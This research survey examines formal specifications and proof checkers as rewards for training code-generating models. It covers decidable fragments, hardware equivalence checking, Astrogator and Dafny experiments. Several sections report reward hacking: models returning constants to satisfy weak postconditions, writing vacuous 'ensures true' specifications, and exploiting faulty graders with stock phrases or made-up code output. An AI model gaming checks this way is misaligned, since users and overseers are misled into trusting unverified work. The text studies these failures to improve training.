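Both are LOOP programs, because a fixed routine simulates one step of q, and H repeats it t times. They are equivalent exactly when q never halts on w, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would solve the halting problem. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) gives essentially this proof. The same argument shows that correctness is undecidable, since "always returns 0" is a valid specification for H.

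Guaranteed halting does make the problem easier. Matos shows that equivalence is a Π2 question for arbitrary programs but only a Π1 question for LOOP programs, so trying every input in turn will eventually expose any program that is wrong. Rice's theorem is also false for LOOP programs. For example, running one on the input 5 settles whether it returns 0 on that input. The run can be very long, though. Meyer and Ritchie show that three levels of nested loops are enough to compute a tower of 2s as high as the input. The program takes about as many steps as the number it computes, which has 19,729 digits for the input 5.

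*The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) shows that equivalence is undecidable for LOOP programs with loops nested two deep and decidable for those without nested loops. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence* that the problem is NP-complete even without nesting, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A useful restricted language therefore has to limit what programs can compute, as well as ensure that they stop.

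### Four decidable fragments

**Finite-state hardware.** A digital circuit has a fixed number of memory bits, so it has finitely many states. Engineers usually describe circuits in a language such as Verilog at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how the memory changes at each clock tick. The specification can be a second design, or a property such as "an acknowledgement follows every request within three ticks". To compare two designs, a checker gives both the same inputs and looks for a reachable pair of states in which their outputs differ. There are finitely many pairs, so the search ends, and its result holds for runs of any length. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of memory bits. Tools avoid listing the pairs one by one, but they can still run out of time or memory on large designs.

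**Presburger arithmetic** is the theory of the integers with addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. An algorithm can remove "for all" and "there exists" from its formulas one at a time until only arithmetic on known numbers remains. For example, "there is an x with a < x < b" becomes a + 1 < b, and "there is an x with y = 2x" becomes "y is even". The worst case takes doubly exponential time, although formulas without "for all" or "there exists" take much less. The theory excludes multiplying two variables because its formulas could then express polynomial equations, which no algorithm can solve in general. A specification in this fragment therefore can't require a result to equal width times height.

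The midpoint in a binary search fits the fragment. This formula expresses that rounding (lo + hi) / 2 down gives a position within the search range:

lo ≤ hi and 2·mid ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2·mid + 1 imply lo ≤ mid ≤ hi.

It is true for all integers, so it would not have caught the overflow bug in Java's library. The fragment can also express the missing requirement, lo + hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1, but someone has to think to add it.

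**The ∃\*∀\* fragment.** Formulas here put every "there exists" before every "for all" and use no functions. Ivy, a tool that Oded Padon and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses this fragment to verify distributed protocols, in which many computers exchange messages. A typical requirement is that no two nodes are both leaders:

for all a and b, leader(a) and leader(b) imply a = b.

To check that a step of the protocol preserves an invariant, Ivy searches for a state in which the invariant holds before the step and fails after it. Suppose such a state has a million nodes. The failure involves only a few of them, and we can delete the rest, since a statement about all nodes remains true when there are fewer of them. If any counterexample exists, a small one does too, so searching up to a known size is enough. This argument would fail with functions such as successor, because the successor of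 a remaining node might be one we deleted.

The search can still take exponential time, and Ivy still needs a certificate, because someone has to supply the invariant. The fragment also can't express counting. To verify a protocol that relies on majority votes, users instead assume that any two majorities share a member, which requires a slight extension of the fragment.

**Policy languages.** Cedar, which Amazon released in 2023, is a language for access rules. This policy lets people view the files they own:

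```
permit (principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

Cedar has no loops, so a set of policies translates into a single formula that an SMT solver can decide. A developer who rewrites the policies can check whether the new set permits any request that the old one denied, and if it does, the solver returns an example. Solving can take exponential time in the worst case, but most policies are small. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so a limit of three downloads a day works only if the application counts the downloads and passes the number to Cedar.

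### Find once the invariants are supplied

Find is written in a language too general for this treatment, because loops over arrays of any length can simulate any other program. But once the model has supplied the loop invariants, the remaining proof obligations contain no loops, and for Find they are all decidable.

In *What's Decidable About Arrays?*, Bradley, Manna and Sipma (2005) identified the fragment that makes this possible. An array property has the form "for every position j that meets some condition, the elements there meet another". The first condition may compare j, using ≤ or =, only with other such positions or with linear expressions in fixed variables, such as i − 1. The second condition may use j only to read an array, as in `a[j]`. This excludes `a[j+1]`, `a[b[j]]` and `a[j] == j`.

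Invariant (A), that `i` stays in range, and the measure that proves termination involve only linear arithmetic. Invariant (B), that `x` does not occur before position `i`, is an array property if we write it as

for all j, 0 ≤ j ≤ i − 1 implies a[j] ≠ x.

The postcondition that excludes earlier matches has the same form. The condition `a[i] == x` has no "for all", so it causes no difficulty.

To check that an iteration preserves (B), the algorithm searches for a counterexample, which is a state where (B) holds and a[i] ≠ x, but a[k] = x for some k from 0 to i. The only "for all" is in (B), and the algorithm replaces it with its instances at i and k, which index a in the formula, and at 0 and i − 1, the limits in (B). The instance at k is "if 0 ≤ k ≤ i − 1, then a[k] ≠ x". Since a[k] = x, k must be greater than i − 1, so k equals i. Then a[i] = x, which contradicts a[i] ≠ x, so there is no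 counterexample and the iteration preserves (B).

Four positions are enough because we could turn any array that satisfied the instances into one that satisfies (B) everywhere, by filling every other position with the value at the nearest of the four. If a position lies between 0 and i − 1, so does the nearest of the four, because they include both limits. In general, the number of instances grows exponentially with the number of positions under "for all", but Find has only one such position.

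The model does the creative work of writing the loop and its invariants, and an algorithm decides whether the resulting proof obligations hold. A rejection would mean that the program or the invariants are wrong, provided the algorithm has time to finish. Dafny doesn't offer this guarantee, because it passes the obligations to a general solver that uses rules of thumb to choose quantifier instances.

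Some programs don't even need the invariants. Alberti, Ghilardi and Sharygina's *Acceleration-based safety decision procedure for programs with arrays* combines the array property fragment with acceleration, which replaces a loop with a formula for the effect of any number of iterations. This makes safety decidable for one class of array programs.

For other programs, no usable invariant exists. *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* describes a program with one loop and three variables that only adds 1, doubles, and halves with rounding down. The program never stops when its variables start at zero, but for every invariant that proves this, no algorithm can decide which states satisfy it. Such an invariant cannot be a Presburger formula, because a machine can always check whether given numbers satisfy a Presburger formula. The division of labour that works for Find would fail here, however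 capable the model.

### Equivalence checking as a reward for hardware code

Hardware design already has rewards of this kind. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Verilog. Code received no reward if it did not compile and part of the reward if it had the right module name and ports. It received the full reward only if `eqy`, an open-source equivalence checker, found it equivalent to a reference design. The trained model solved 49.6% of the expert-written problems in the VerilogEval benchmark on the first attempt. On RTLLM, a set of 29 larger design tasks, its success rate within five attempts was 68.9%, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier system trained with reinforcement learning.

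Shi and Gao compared learning algorithms but always used the same reward, so their results don't show how much the equivalence checks contributed. The references are also a weak point. GPT-4 wrote the problems, the reference designs and the tests, and Shi and Gao kept the designs that compiled, passed those tests and satisfied a grading model. If a reference had a fault that the tests missed, the equivalence checker would accept only designs that reproduced it.

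Hardware tests vary widely in quality. *NoTB* (2026) examined designs by four independently trained model families and selected those on which all four agreed in simulation. Between 43% and 84% of the selected designs were correct, depending only on which model wrote the tests. *NoTB* instead requires a proof that the designs are equivalent on all inputs. This rules out agreement that exists only because the tests missed differences between the designs, but all four models could still misread the task in the same way.

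The case for equivalence checking is strongest when a task must leave behaviour unchanged. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), AI agents rewrite a circuit to use less power, mainly by stopping the clock in idle parts. The system accepts a change only if a checker proves the new circuit equivalent to the original. The change must also lower the measured power, keep the area within 10% of the original's, and meet the timing requirements.

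Someone has to provide the reference for new designs. *FormalRTL* (2026) uses software models as the reference and has produced verified designs of more than 1,000 lines, though these were usually larger and slower than designs by human engineers. It also reports a shortage of well-maintained open-source tools for comparing C programs with RTL.

A decidable question can still go unanswered in practice. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) counts a design as a failure if the equivalence check times out or ends in an error, so a correct design can fail. For circuits with memory, *NotSoTiny* (2025) establishes equivalence only up to a bounded depth, so errors beyond that depth can again be missed.

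A formal guarantee can also lower a system's score when the task is faulty. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) produces designs guaranteed to satisfy a formal contract. Some benchmark problems had written requirements that contradicted their tests, and none of the system's five designs for those problems passed. A single call to a language model, with no guarantee, passed more of these problems.

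### What drops out of the specification

A requirement that the fragment can't express has to go somewhere. If the team simply leaves it out, the reward becomes decidable at the cost of a larger specification error. Sorting is a simple example. The array property fragment can require a sorted result:

for all j and k, 0 ≤ j ≤ k ≤ n − 1 implies a[j] ≤ a[k].

A sorting program must also keep the original elements, with the same number of copies of each, and the fragment has no way to count copies. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that fills the array with zeros earns the full reward. The team could keep the second requirement and ask the model for a proof, but then it would no longer be relying on the fragment.

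Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) met this problem in training, in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*. Their models translate English requirements into hardware assertions, which are formal properties that a circuit must satisfy, and a bounded checker compares each assertion with a reference. The checker does not support liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually without setting a deadline. In one experiment with GRPO, an assertion equivalent to the reference earned 1, a weaker one 0.6, a stronger one 0.4, and an unsupported one that compiled 0.15. If the reference is a liveness property, every attempt that compiles therefore earns 0.15, and the model cannot learn from the reward which of them are correct.

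The gap in the checker did limited damage, however. In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues dropped the attempts the checker did not support and used it to choose which of the model's remaining attempts a larger model should correct. On one of the two test sets, the trained model still beat the larger model by 11.4 percentage points on liveness assertions. An earlier stage of training had included examples of such assertions, which may explain the limited damage.

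Some teams state openly what their methods do not cover. Avni and colleagues, for example, treat free-form prose and the correctness of specifications as separate problems outside the scope of their certificates. A restricted language leaves nothing out when it can express the whole requirement, as it often can for access rules.

### Short specifications that people can read

Supporters of small languages can reply that they make specifications short enough for people to review, which reduces specification error. This is part of the reasoning behind Astrogator, the system that Councilman and colleagues built for Ansible. Before the system checks any code, the user approves a formal query such as this one:

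```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word `remote` makes clear which machine holds the file. A hand-written knowledge base supplies details that users may not know, such as Debian's name for the `numpy` package, `python3-numpy`. Astrogator translates the query and the program into the same small language, which describes changes to a computer's state. It then works out what each would do, following both branches when the outcome depends on something unknown, such as whether a file exists. It accepts a program that makes every change in the query, even if the program makes other changes too. Councilman and colleagues think the method suits Ansible partly because Ansible's loops are simple, and doubt it would work as well for general-purpose languages.

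The evaluation of Astrogator used 1,260 programs, ten from each of six language models for each of 21 tasks. Tests on virtual machines, with some manual inspection, identified 334 programs as correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of these (82.9%) and rejected 856 of the 926 wrong ones (92.4%).

Those totals look good, but a method like GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and some tasks went badly:

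| Task | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a file | none written | 49 of 60 |
| Install and configure a mail server | 0 of 1 | 2 of 59 |
| Set an environment variable permanently | 5 of 27 | 0 of 33 |
| Allow a group to use `sudo` without a password | 0 of 7 | 0 of 53 |

Councilman and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts. If someone did, the model would be rewarded only for wrong programs on the first two tasks and never rewarded on the last. The copying task accounts for 49 of the 70 wrong programs that Astrogator accepted. Without it, 93% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 79.8% overall.

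Most of the wrong programs were accepted because they would work under some extra assumption. A program that copies the file from the wrong machine, for instance, has the right effect if that machine has an identical file. Astrogator lists such assumptions for the user to judge, but the evaluation did not use these lists, and nobody could read them for every attempt in a training run. Rejecting every program that makes an extra assumption would exclude reasonable ones, such as a program that relies on `git` already being installed.

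Seven other wrong programs exposed gaps in very short specifications. One query asked for a file to be created if it did not exist, and some programs overwrote the file when it did. Another asked for a restart if one was needed, and some programs always restarted the machine. Neither query covered the case where its condition was false. Councilman and colleagues suggest changing the language so that such queries forbid the action in that case. That one change would correct every query of this kind, whereas a team with thousands of Dafny specifications would have to find and fix each gap individually.

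Astrogator rejected 57 correct programs, 39 of them because it recognised only one of several valid answers. For example, it accepted `LC_ALL=C` but not `LC_ALL="C"`. Another nine used shell commands, which can run almost any code and so take a program outside the restricted language. The models were prompted to avoid shell commands, but 130 programs contained them.

The evaluation did not test whether users can review the queries reliably. Councilman and colleagues wrote all 21 themselves, and no users took part. The language so far covers mainly files, software packages and user accounts. Extending it to the rest of Ansible would give users more to learn before they could judge a query.

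## Whether training finds the gaps in specifications

A weak specification does no harm in training until the model submits a program that exploits it, and only experiments can show whether models find the gaps. The most direct experiment so far is in a master's thesis from MIT.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Dafny programs. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks were programming exercises from the APPS collection, translated into Dafny. Each prompt contained an English description, a formal specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and an empty method for the model to fill in.

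The model made eight attempts at each training task, and a variant of GRPO compared them. An attempt earned

- 1 if it compiled, verified and passed a check for cheating;
- 0.1 if it compiled and passed the check but did not verify;
- 0 otherwise.

The check compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and rejected commands that make Dafny skip a proof. The model therefore had to meet the specification as given.

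The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 steps. It then fell to 0.539 by step 500, while the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752, which is a sign of overfitting. The average reward limits the possible range of the pass rate. If a share v of the programs verified, the average lies between v and v + 0.1(1 − v), depending on how many of the others compiled. An average of 0.581 therefore means between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.

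### Short answers to weak specifications

Tan then read the model's answers to five validation tasks, which the training software had logged at every checkpoint. The verified programs were mostly very short, and they changed less and less as training went on.

In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`. The model submitted `result := 0`, and Dafny correctly accepted it. The program does not solve the packing problem, so the reward was false.

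Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function that the prompt defined as a·b − a − b + 1. The model called the helper, which returned the right area and earned the full reward without the model working anything out. Tan counts both this case and the cowbell case as specification hacking, although a user would have reason to complain only about the cowbell program.

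Both tasks came from the validation set, so the model had not trained on them. But five tasks out of 265 are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from such answers. The untrained model may have tried constant answers too and failed on Dafny's syntax, so the low starting reward doesn't prove that the model had to learn the trick.

The partial reward of 0.1 for code that compiles created another shortcut. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so if no attempt at a hard task verifies but half of them compile, those that compile get an advantage of +1, the same as if they had verified. On hard tasks, this trains the model to write code that merely compiles, and Tan saw its answers settle into such templates.

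### Training on filtered tasks

To repair the data, Tan took a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one from 0 to 3 on three scales: how well the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. The filter allowed a little leakage but removed unfaithful and trivial tasks, leaving 1,149. Only 196 of 677 tasks from APPS passed, compared with 294 of 443 from DafnyBench. Some rejected tasks had sound specifications but were too easy. Claude may also have missed weak specifications or rejected good ones.

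Tan trained twice on the filtered tasks, and the table compares the results on held-out tasks with those of the original run.

| Run | What the numbers measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 7B model | average staged reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks, 7B model | average staged reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks, 30B model, up to four attempts | share of tasks verified | 0.054 | 0.325 | 0.311 |

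The 7B model's reward peaked after 120 steps and had fallen by more than half by step 150. The reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. The final average of 0.097 is possible even if no programs were verified, as long as nearly all of them compiled. The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the original reward was false, because the filtered tasks were also harder, came from more sources and required a different output format.

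The last run used a newer model with 30 billion parameters, which could revise its program up to three times after reading Dafny's error messages. Within four attempts, the trained model produced verified programs for 31.1% of the held-out tasks, up from 5.4% before training. The thesis instead compares the 31.1% with the previous run's 9.7%. That comparison is less fair because the model, the training software, the reward and the number of attempts had all changed, and the 9.7% is an average staged reward.

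Part of that gain came from learning the output format, since malformed replies fell from roughly 70% of the model's turns to 1–2%. The error messages seem to have helped little with repairs. In a sample of 320 logged validation runs, 90 ended in a verified program, and 87 of those verified on the first attempt.

### Why weak tasks dominate learning

Tan explains the slow progress on the filtered tasks with a short formula. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO learns from a task only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

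1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all attempts succeed and that all fail.

Suppose a task has a weak specification, and the model finds a simple exploit in 30% of its attempts. With K = 8 attempts per group, the chance of a mixed group, in which some attempts pass and others fail, is 1 − 0.3⁸ − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A task with a sound specification that the model solves 1% of the time produces a mixed group only about 8% of the time. If a training set had equal numbers of both kinds of task, more than nine in ten of the groups that changed the model would come from tasks with weak specifications.

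The same imbalance arises within a single task. If 30% of attempts exploit the gap and 1% are honest solutions with a valid proof, about 97% of the accepted programs are exploits, so the update makes the exploit more common. Once 99% of attempts exploit the gap by returning a constant, only 8% of groups are mixed, and further training on the task barely changes the model.

Filtering out weak tasks makes the reward more faithful but leaves the model with less to learn from. Tan suggests choosing tasks that the model solves some of the time and moving on to harder ones as it improves. On its own, this rule would favour weak specifications, because a task with an easy exploit also has a middling success rate at first, so Tan also wants to keep screening the specifications.

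Partial credit for unfinished proofs is another remedy. Ma and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of proof obligations it met, with a large bonus for a complete proof. They fixed the list of obligations in advance, so a model could not improve its score by adding trivial invariants. Their 35-billion-parameter model verified 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench tasks, compared with 71.0% when it trained on an all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit makes difficult but well-specified tasks more useful for training, but it does not correct a weak postcondition, because the obligations come from the specification as written.

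### What false positives do to training

Researchers who study faulty rewards call a reward for a wrong answer a false positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when a grader makes random mistakes. Let w be the probability that an attempt at some task is wrong, and let J be the difference between two acceptance rates:

J = P(accepted | right) − P(accepted | wrong).

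In their idealised model of training, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J has a fixed sign, so J alone determines the direction. If right programs pass more often than wrong ones, w shrinks towards 0 and the mistakes only slow this down. If wrong programs pass more often, w grows towards 1. The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, and the direction of learning did change at J = 0.

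If the checker is sound and the specification matches the intent, no wrong program passes, so J cannot be negative, however many correct programs fail for lack of a proof. With a weak specification, J can be negative. In the earlier example of eight attempts at Find, with the third postcondition missing from the specification, all three wrong programs passed but only one of the five correct ones did. That gives J = 1/5 − 3/3 = −0.8, so training on this task makes correct programs rarer.

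Tests seldom produce such a low value, because a correct program can pass them without a proof. If almost every correct program passes, J stays near or above zero even when the tests also accept every wrong program. A weak specification can therefore do more damage than an equally weak test suite, because the proof checker rejects correct programs that lack a proof while accepting exploits that have one.

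The equation treats all wrong programs alike, but a gap in a specification lets through only certain ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied grading mistakes that follow a pattern. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using deliberately faulty graders. Graders that made random mistakes, or that rejected right answers in a certain format, mostly delayed learning. But when a grader accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a faultless grader.

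When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of their answers and still did the arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start of training and how well it correlates with correct answers. They measure this correlation as the average advantage a perfect grader would have given to all answers that show the behaviour. Behaviour that was common at the start and correlated with wrong answers led to collapse.

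Returning 0 for `result >= 0` fits that description, since it is easy to write and almost always wrong. Calling the farm helper is just as easy, but it gives the right answer. The comparison is limited because "python" earned a reward on every question, while a weak postcondition affects only its own task. A model that reads the specification might learn to return constants only where they pass, which would confine the damage to the weak tasks. The team lists code generation and formal reasoning among the areas where these effects still need to be tested.

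Their experiments also show that the number of mistakes a grader makes can be a poor guide to how well training will go. One grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, above or below. When the team narrowed this to answers on one side only, fewer wrong answers passed, but training went worse, probably because the grader now pushed the model's answers consistently too high or consistently too low. Closing some of the gaps in a specification might make training worse in a similar way.

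Using a faultless grader at every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. A team that trains on proofs could use hidden tests in the grader's place, although real tests are not faultless.

The faults in these experiments were deliberate, and faults that occur naturally are sometimes much less harmful. In Zhang's experiment, training on the original MBPP tests instead of a much larger set made almost no difference to results on held-out tasks, although the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set in the main experiment and found that 47.6% were actually wrong. Such programs were as common in the first steps as later on, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Training apparently rewarded mistakes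 the model was already making and did not teach it new ones.

Tan's results look worse, probably for two reasons. A wrong program that passes a test suite is usually a real attempt with a bug, whereas `result := 0` is much easier to write than a real attempt. MBPP solutions also need no proof, so correct programs kept earning rewards alongside the wrong ones. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, and nobody has yet compared weak and strong specifications on the same tasks, as Zhang did with weak and strong tests.

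Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and came to a similar view: whether a model can learn to trigger a mistake matters more than how often the mistake occurs. Natural faults can do great harm once a model learns to trigger them. In one study, the grader was a language model that tended to accept answers with a stock opening phrase, and after training about 94% of the answers consisted only of "Thought Process:". In another case, which closely resembles a weak specification, the task was to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer gave the right labels. After training, models often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

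### When the model writes the specification

A model has even more freedom if it writes the specification itself, because it can write the postcondition `ensures true`, which holds for every program. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications and proof annotations to finished Dafny programs. When they rewarded only compiling and verifying, the share of verified answers rose, but the specifications got steadily worse. The models left out the clauses they could not prove and wrote trivial ones that always passed.

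The team then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checked two implications:

- the reference precondition implies the model's precondition;
- for inputs that meet the reference precondition, the model's postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

The implication between preconditions stops the model from excluding inputs that the reference allows, and the one between postconditions stops it from guaranteeing less about the output than the reference does. With this reward, the quality of the specifications stopped falling, though the share that verified dropped slightly. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the references, and where a reference is weak, a weak specification can still earn the reward.

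*SpecRL* gives an example of such a bar. A method called `findItem` reports whether a list contains a given name. The reference specification requires only that the name be in the list when the method reports a match, so a method that never reports a match would meet it. A model trained with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues added a requirement that the method report a match in the first position. The resulting specification was stronger than the reference and earned the full reward. It still allowed the method to miss a match anywhere else in the list, but the model had no incentive to improve it.

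*SpecRL* uses a finer measure. Its pipeline runs the finished program on some inputs, replaces the outputs with wrong ones, and rewards a specification for each wrong output it rules out. If the task is to find the largest number in [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the right output is 5 and the wrong ones include 3, 14 and 100. The weak postcondition from earlier, which only requires the result to be at least as large as every element, rules out 3 but not 14 or 100.

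*SpecRL* gives an answer 0.2 for being readable and compiling, another 0.3 for verifying, and up to 0.5 for ruling out wrong outputs. Under these rules alone, the vacuous specification `ensures true` would earn 0.5, while a serious specification that narrowly failed to verify would earn 0.2. *SpecRL* therefore gives vacuous specifications a reward of 0.

On a benchmark of longer programs, the specifications from a 7-billion-parameter model ruled out 18.2% of the wrong outputs before this training and 24.3% after it. With the reward based on references, they ruled out 17.6%. Another experiment used a smaller model and left out the reward for verifying. Its specifications ruled out more wrong outputs than with the full reward, 29.4% instead of 22.2%, but fewer specifications verified than before training. The model had begun to write specifications that weren't true of the program or that it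 couldn't prove.

This method compares a specification with the program, but it doesn't compare either one with what anyone wanted the program to do. If the finished program were the faulty version of Find that skips the first element, a specification that described the fault exactly would score best.

### Specifications written as exercises

Wilf and colleagues avoid the question of intent by having a model write specifications purely as exercises. This proposer model is given some existing specifications, each labelled with how difficult it has been so far, and writes new ones for Verus. A solver model makes ten attempts at each, then trains on verified solutions, at most one per specification.

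Nobody had a particular purpose in mind for these programs, so their specifications can't fail to capture one. If the proposer writes `result >= 0` as the specification, the exercise is easy and returning 0 is a valid solution. In this sense the team is right to call the reward "non-exploitable". Whether training on such exercises helps with tasks people care about is still an open question.

Training on the new exercises helped on two held-out sets of specifications, based on the MBPP and HumanEval exercises. A solver with 3 billion parameters solved 25.3% of the MBPP tasks and 16.2% of the HumanEval tasks at the first attempt, while a model trained only on the original specifications solved 11.0% of each. Training on all attempts, verified or not, reduced the results to 11.3% and 7.8%. The checker's verdicts were therefore useful, even though no person had reviewed the exercises.

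Easy exercises are still overrepresented in this kind of training. If the solver makes ten attempts, a specification that it meets 30% of the time has a 97% chance of yielding a training example, and one that it meets 1% of the time has about a 10% chance. The team tried to balance this by requesting equal numbers of exercises at four levels of difficulty, but the proposer's exercises matched those levels only loosely. The solver succeeded in 55% of attempts at the exercises meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

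### Results on independent tests

In most of these results, a proof checker also decides what counts as a success. For example, the success rate of Ma and colleagues' model on HumanEval tasks in Verus rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although the model was trained only on Dafny. That suggests a general skill at writing verified programs. But if the benchmark's specifications are weak, a program that exploits them also counts as a success.

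Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment on real issues in Python projects, in which the model had to submit a patch together with a separate program that modelled the required behaviour and came with a proof. The projects' own tests, which the model never saw, gave an independent measure of whether the patch resolved the issue. During training, the share of held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, while the share of verified programs rose from 76.1% to 88.1%. If the model had mainly been learning to exploit weak specifications, there would be little reason to expect better patches.

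The proofs may not have caused the improvement, however, because the reward also included the results of each project's tests on the training issues. The verifier checked only the separate program, never the patch. In this run the model also had help from a second model trained to complete proofs. Without that help, the share of resolved issues went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend during training. The final figure for each run comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out issues, which inflates it somewhat. Training the same model on the test results alone would show how much the proofs contribute.

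## Whether specifications can themselves be checked

A model in training quickly finds weak specifications, so teams want to find them before training starts. Tan asked a language model to rate specifications. Other methods check the specification with a solver, or test whether it rejects incorrect programs and outputs. Some of these methods have found faults in software that experts had already verified.

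### Whether an answer exists, and whether it is the only one

One check that needs only the specification is to prove that every valid input has at least one output that meets the postconditions. This catches contradictions such as the one in the earlier version of Find, which allowed no answer when `x` was absent. A verified program that always stops also proves that such outputs exist, so this check is most useful for tasks that nobody has solved yet.

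The other check is uniqueness, which means that two different outputs never meet the postconditions for the same input. For Find, the statement to prove is:

for all a, x, i and k, if i and k both meet the postconditions for a and x, then i = k.

As explained earlier, this is true with all three postconditions. Without the third, it is false, and a solver can show this with the array [7] and x = 7, where both 0 and 1 are acceptable because 1 is the array's length.

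A specification that accepts only one answer may still accept the wrong one. The three postconditions of Find pass both checks, yet they are wrong for a user who wants the last entry in a log. Some good specifications fail the uniqueness check because their tasks have several right answers.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, found such proofs impractical in Lean and used random tests instead. Each test takes an input with a known right answer and checks that the input meets the precondition and the answer meets the postcondition. It then looks for other outputs that meet the postcondition by trying random values and small changes to the right answer, such as flipping true to false or deleting an element from a list.

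In one example, a program has to report whether an array is sorted or is a rotation of a sorted array. A draft specification required the array to have this property if the result was true, but required nothing if the result was false. The tool found that the draft therefore accepted false as well as true for [1, 2, 3], and a program that always returned false would have met it.

### Trying wrong programs and wrong outputs

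When a task comes from a bug report, the specification should reject the old code, which is known to be wrong. Lahiri cites an experiment of this kind on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, where postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight. Rejecting one known bug is weak evidence that a specification is complete. Even without its third postcondition, Find's specification rejects the faulty version that starts at index 1, because that version returns 1 for an empty array.

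Mutation testing uses many wrong programs. A tool makes small changes to a correct program and runs the verifier on each altered version, called a mutant. A mutant that still verifies may point to a gap in the specification. Here are four mutants of Find's loop, checked without the third postcondition and with only invariant (A), which keeps `i` in range:

| Change to the loop | What the mutant does | Verdict |
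|---|---|---|
| Start at 1 instead of 0 | Returns 1 for an empty array | Rejected |
| Add 2 instead of 1 | Can step past the end of the array | Rejected |
| Continue while `a[i] == x` instead of `a[i] != x` | Can return an index that does not hold `x` | Rejected |
| Drop the test `a[i] != x` | Always returns the array's length | Accepted |

The specification rejects three of the four mutants, although a program that never reads the array can satisfy it. A high rejection rate can therefore be misleading, and the surviving mutants deserve more attention than the score. Leftover annotations can also hide the gap in the postconditions. If the loop still has invariant (B), that `x` does not occur before position `i`, Dafny rejects the fourth mutant for breaking the invariant, even though the mutant satisfies the postconditions.

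In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs. They examined by hand 284 mutants (changed programs) that still verified, and found five weak specifications. A mutant can also verify because the change doesn't affect what the program does. Program equivalence is undecidable, so no algorithm can recognise all such cases, and a person has to look at these mutants.

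A tool can also alter the outputs instead of the code, which requires only some examples with known answers. Lahiri's check used this method to expose a flaw in the specification for finding the elements two arrays share. Expert reviewers had called the specification "strong", but an empty list always meets it, because it requires every element of the result to be in both arrays without requiring every shared element to be in the result. Replacing `==>` ("implies") with `<==>` ("if and only if") in the first postcondition corrects this. Amaral and colleagues show the same gap by deleting the lines of code that add elements to the result. The program still verifies, even though it now always returns an empty list.

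The corrected specification accepts [3, 2] as well as [2, 3], which is fine if the user doesn't care about the order. To allow for such cases, Lahiri measures the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects instead of requiring it to reject them all.

The result depends on which outputs the tool tries. For Find without its third postcondition, given the array [7, 5, 7] and x = 7, the right answer is 0. Adding or subtracting 1 gives 1 and −1, and the specification rejects both, so this example doesn't reveal the gap. The array [3, 5] with x = 5 does reveal it, because the right answer is 1 and adding 1 gives 2, the array's length, which the specification accepts.

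The most direct way to check a specification is to search for a wrong program that passes verification against it. Training does this anyway, as Tan's cowbell example showed, but a team can do it beforehand by asking a capable model to write such a program. Someone or something must then judge whether the program is wrong.

### Faults in verified systems

In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the specifications of six open-source systems that came with complete proofs. They found ten faults, at least one in each system, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten.

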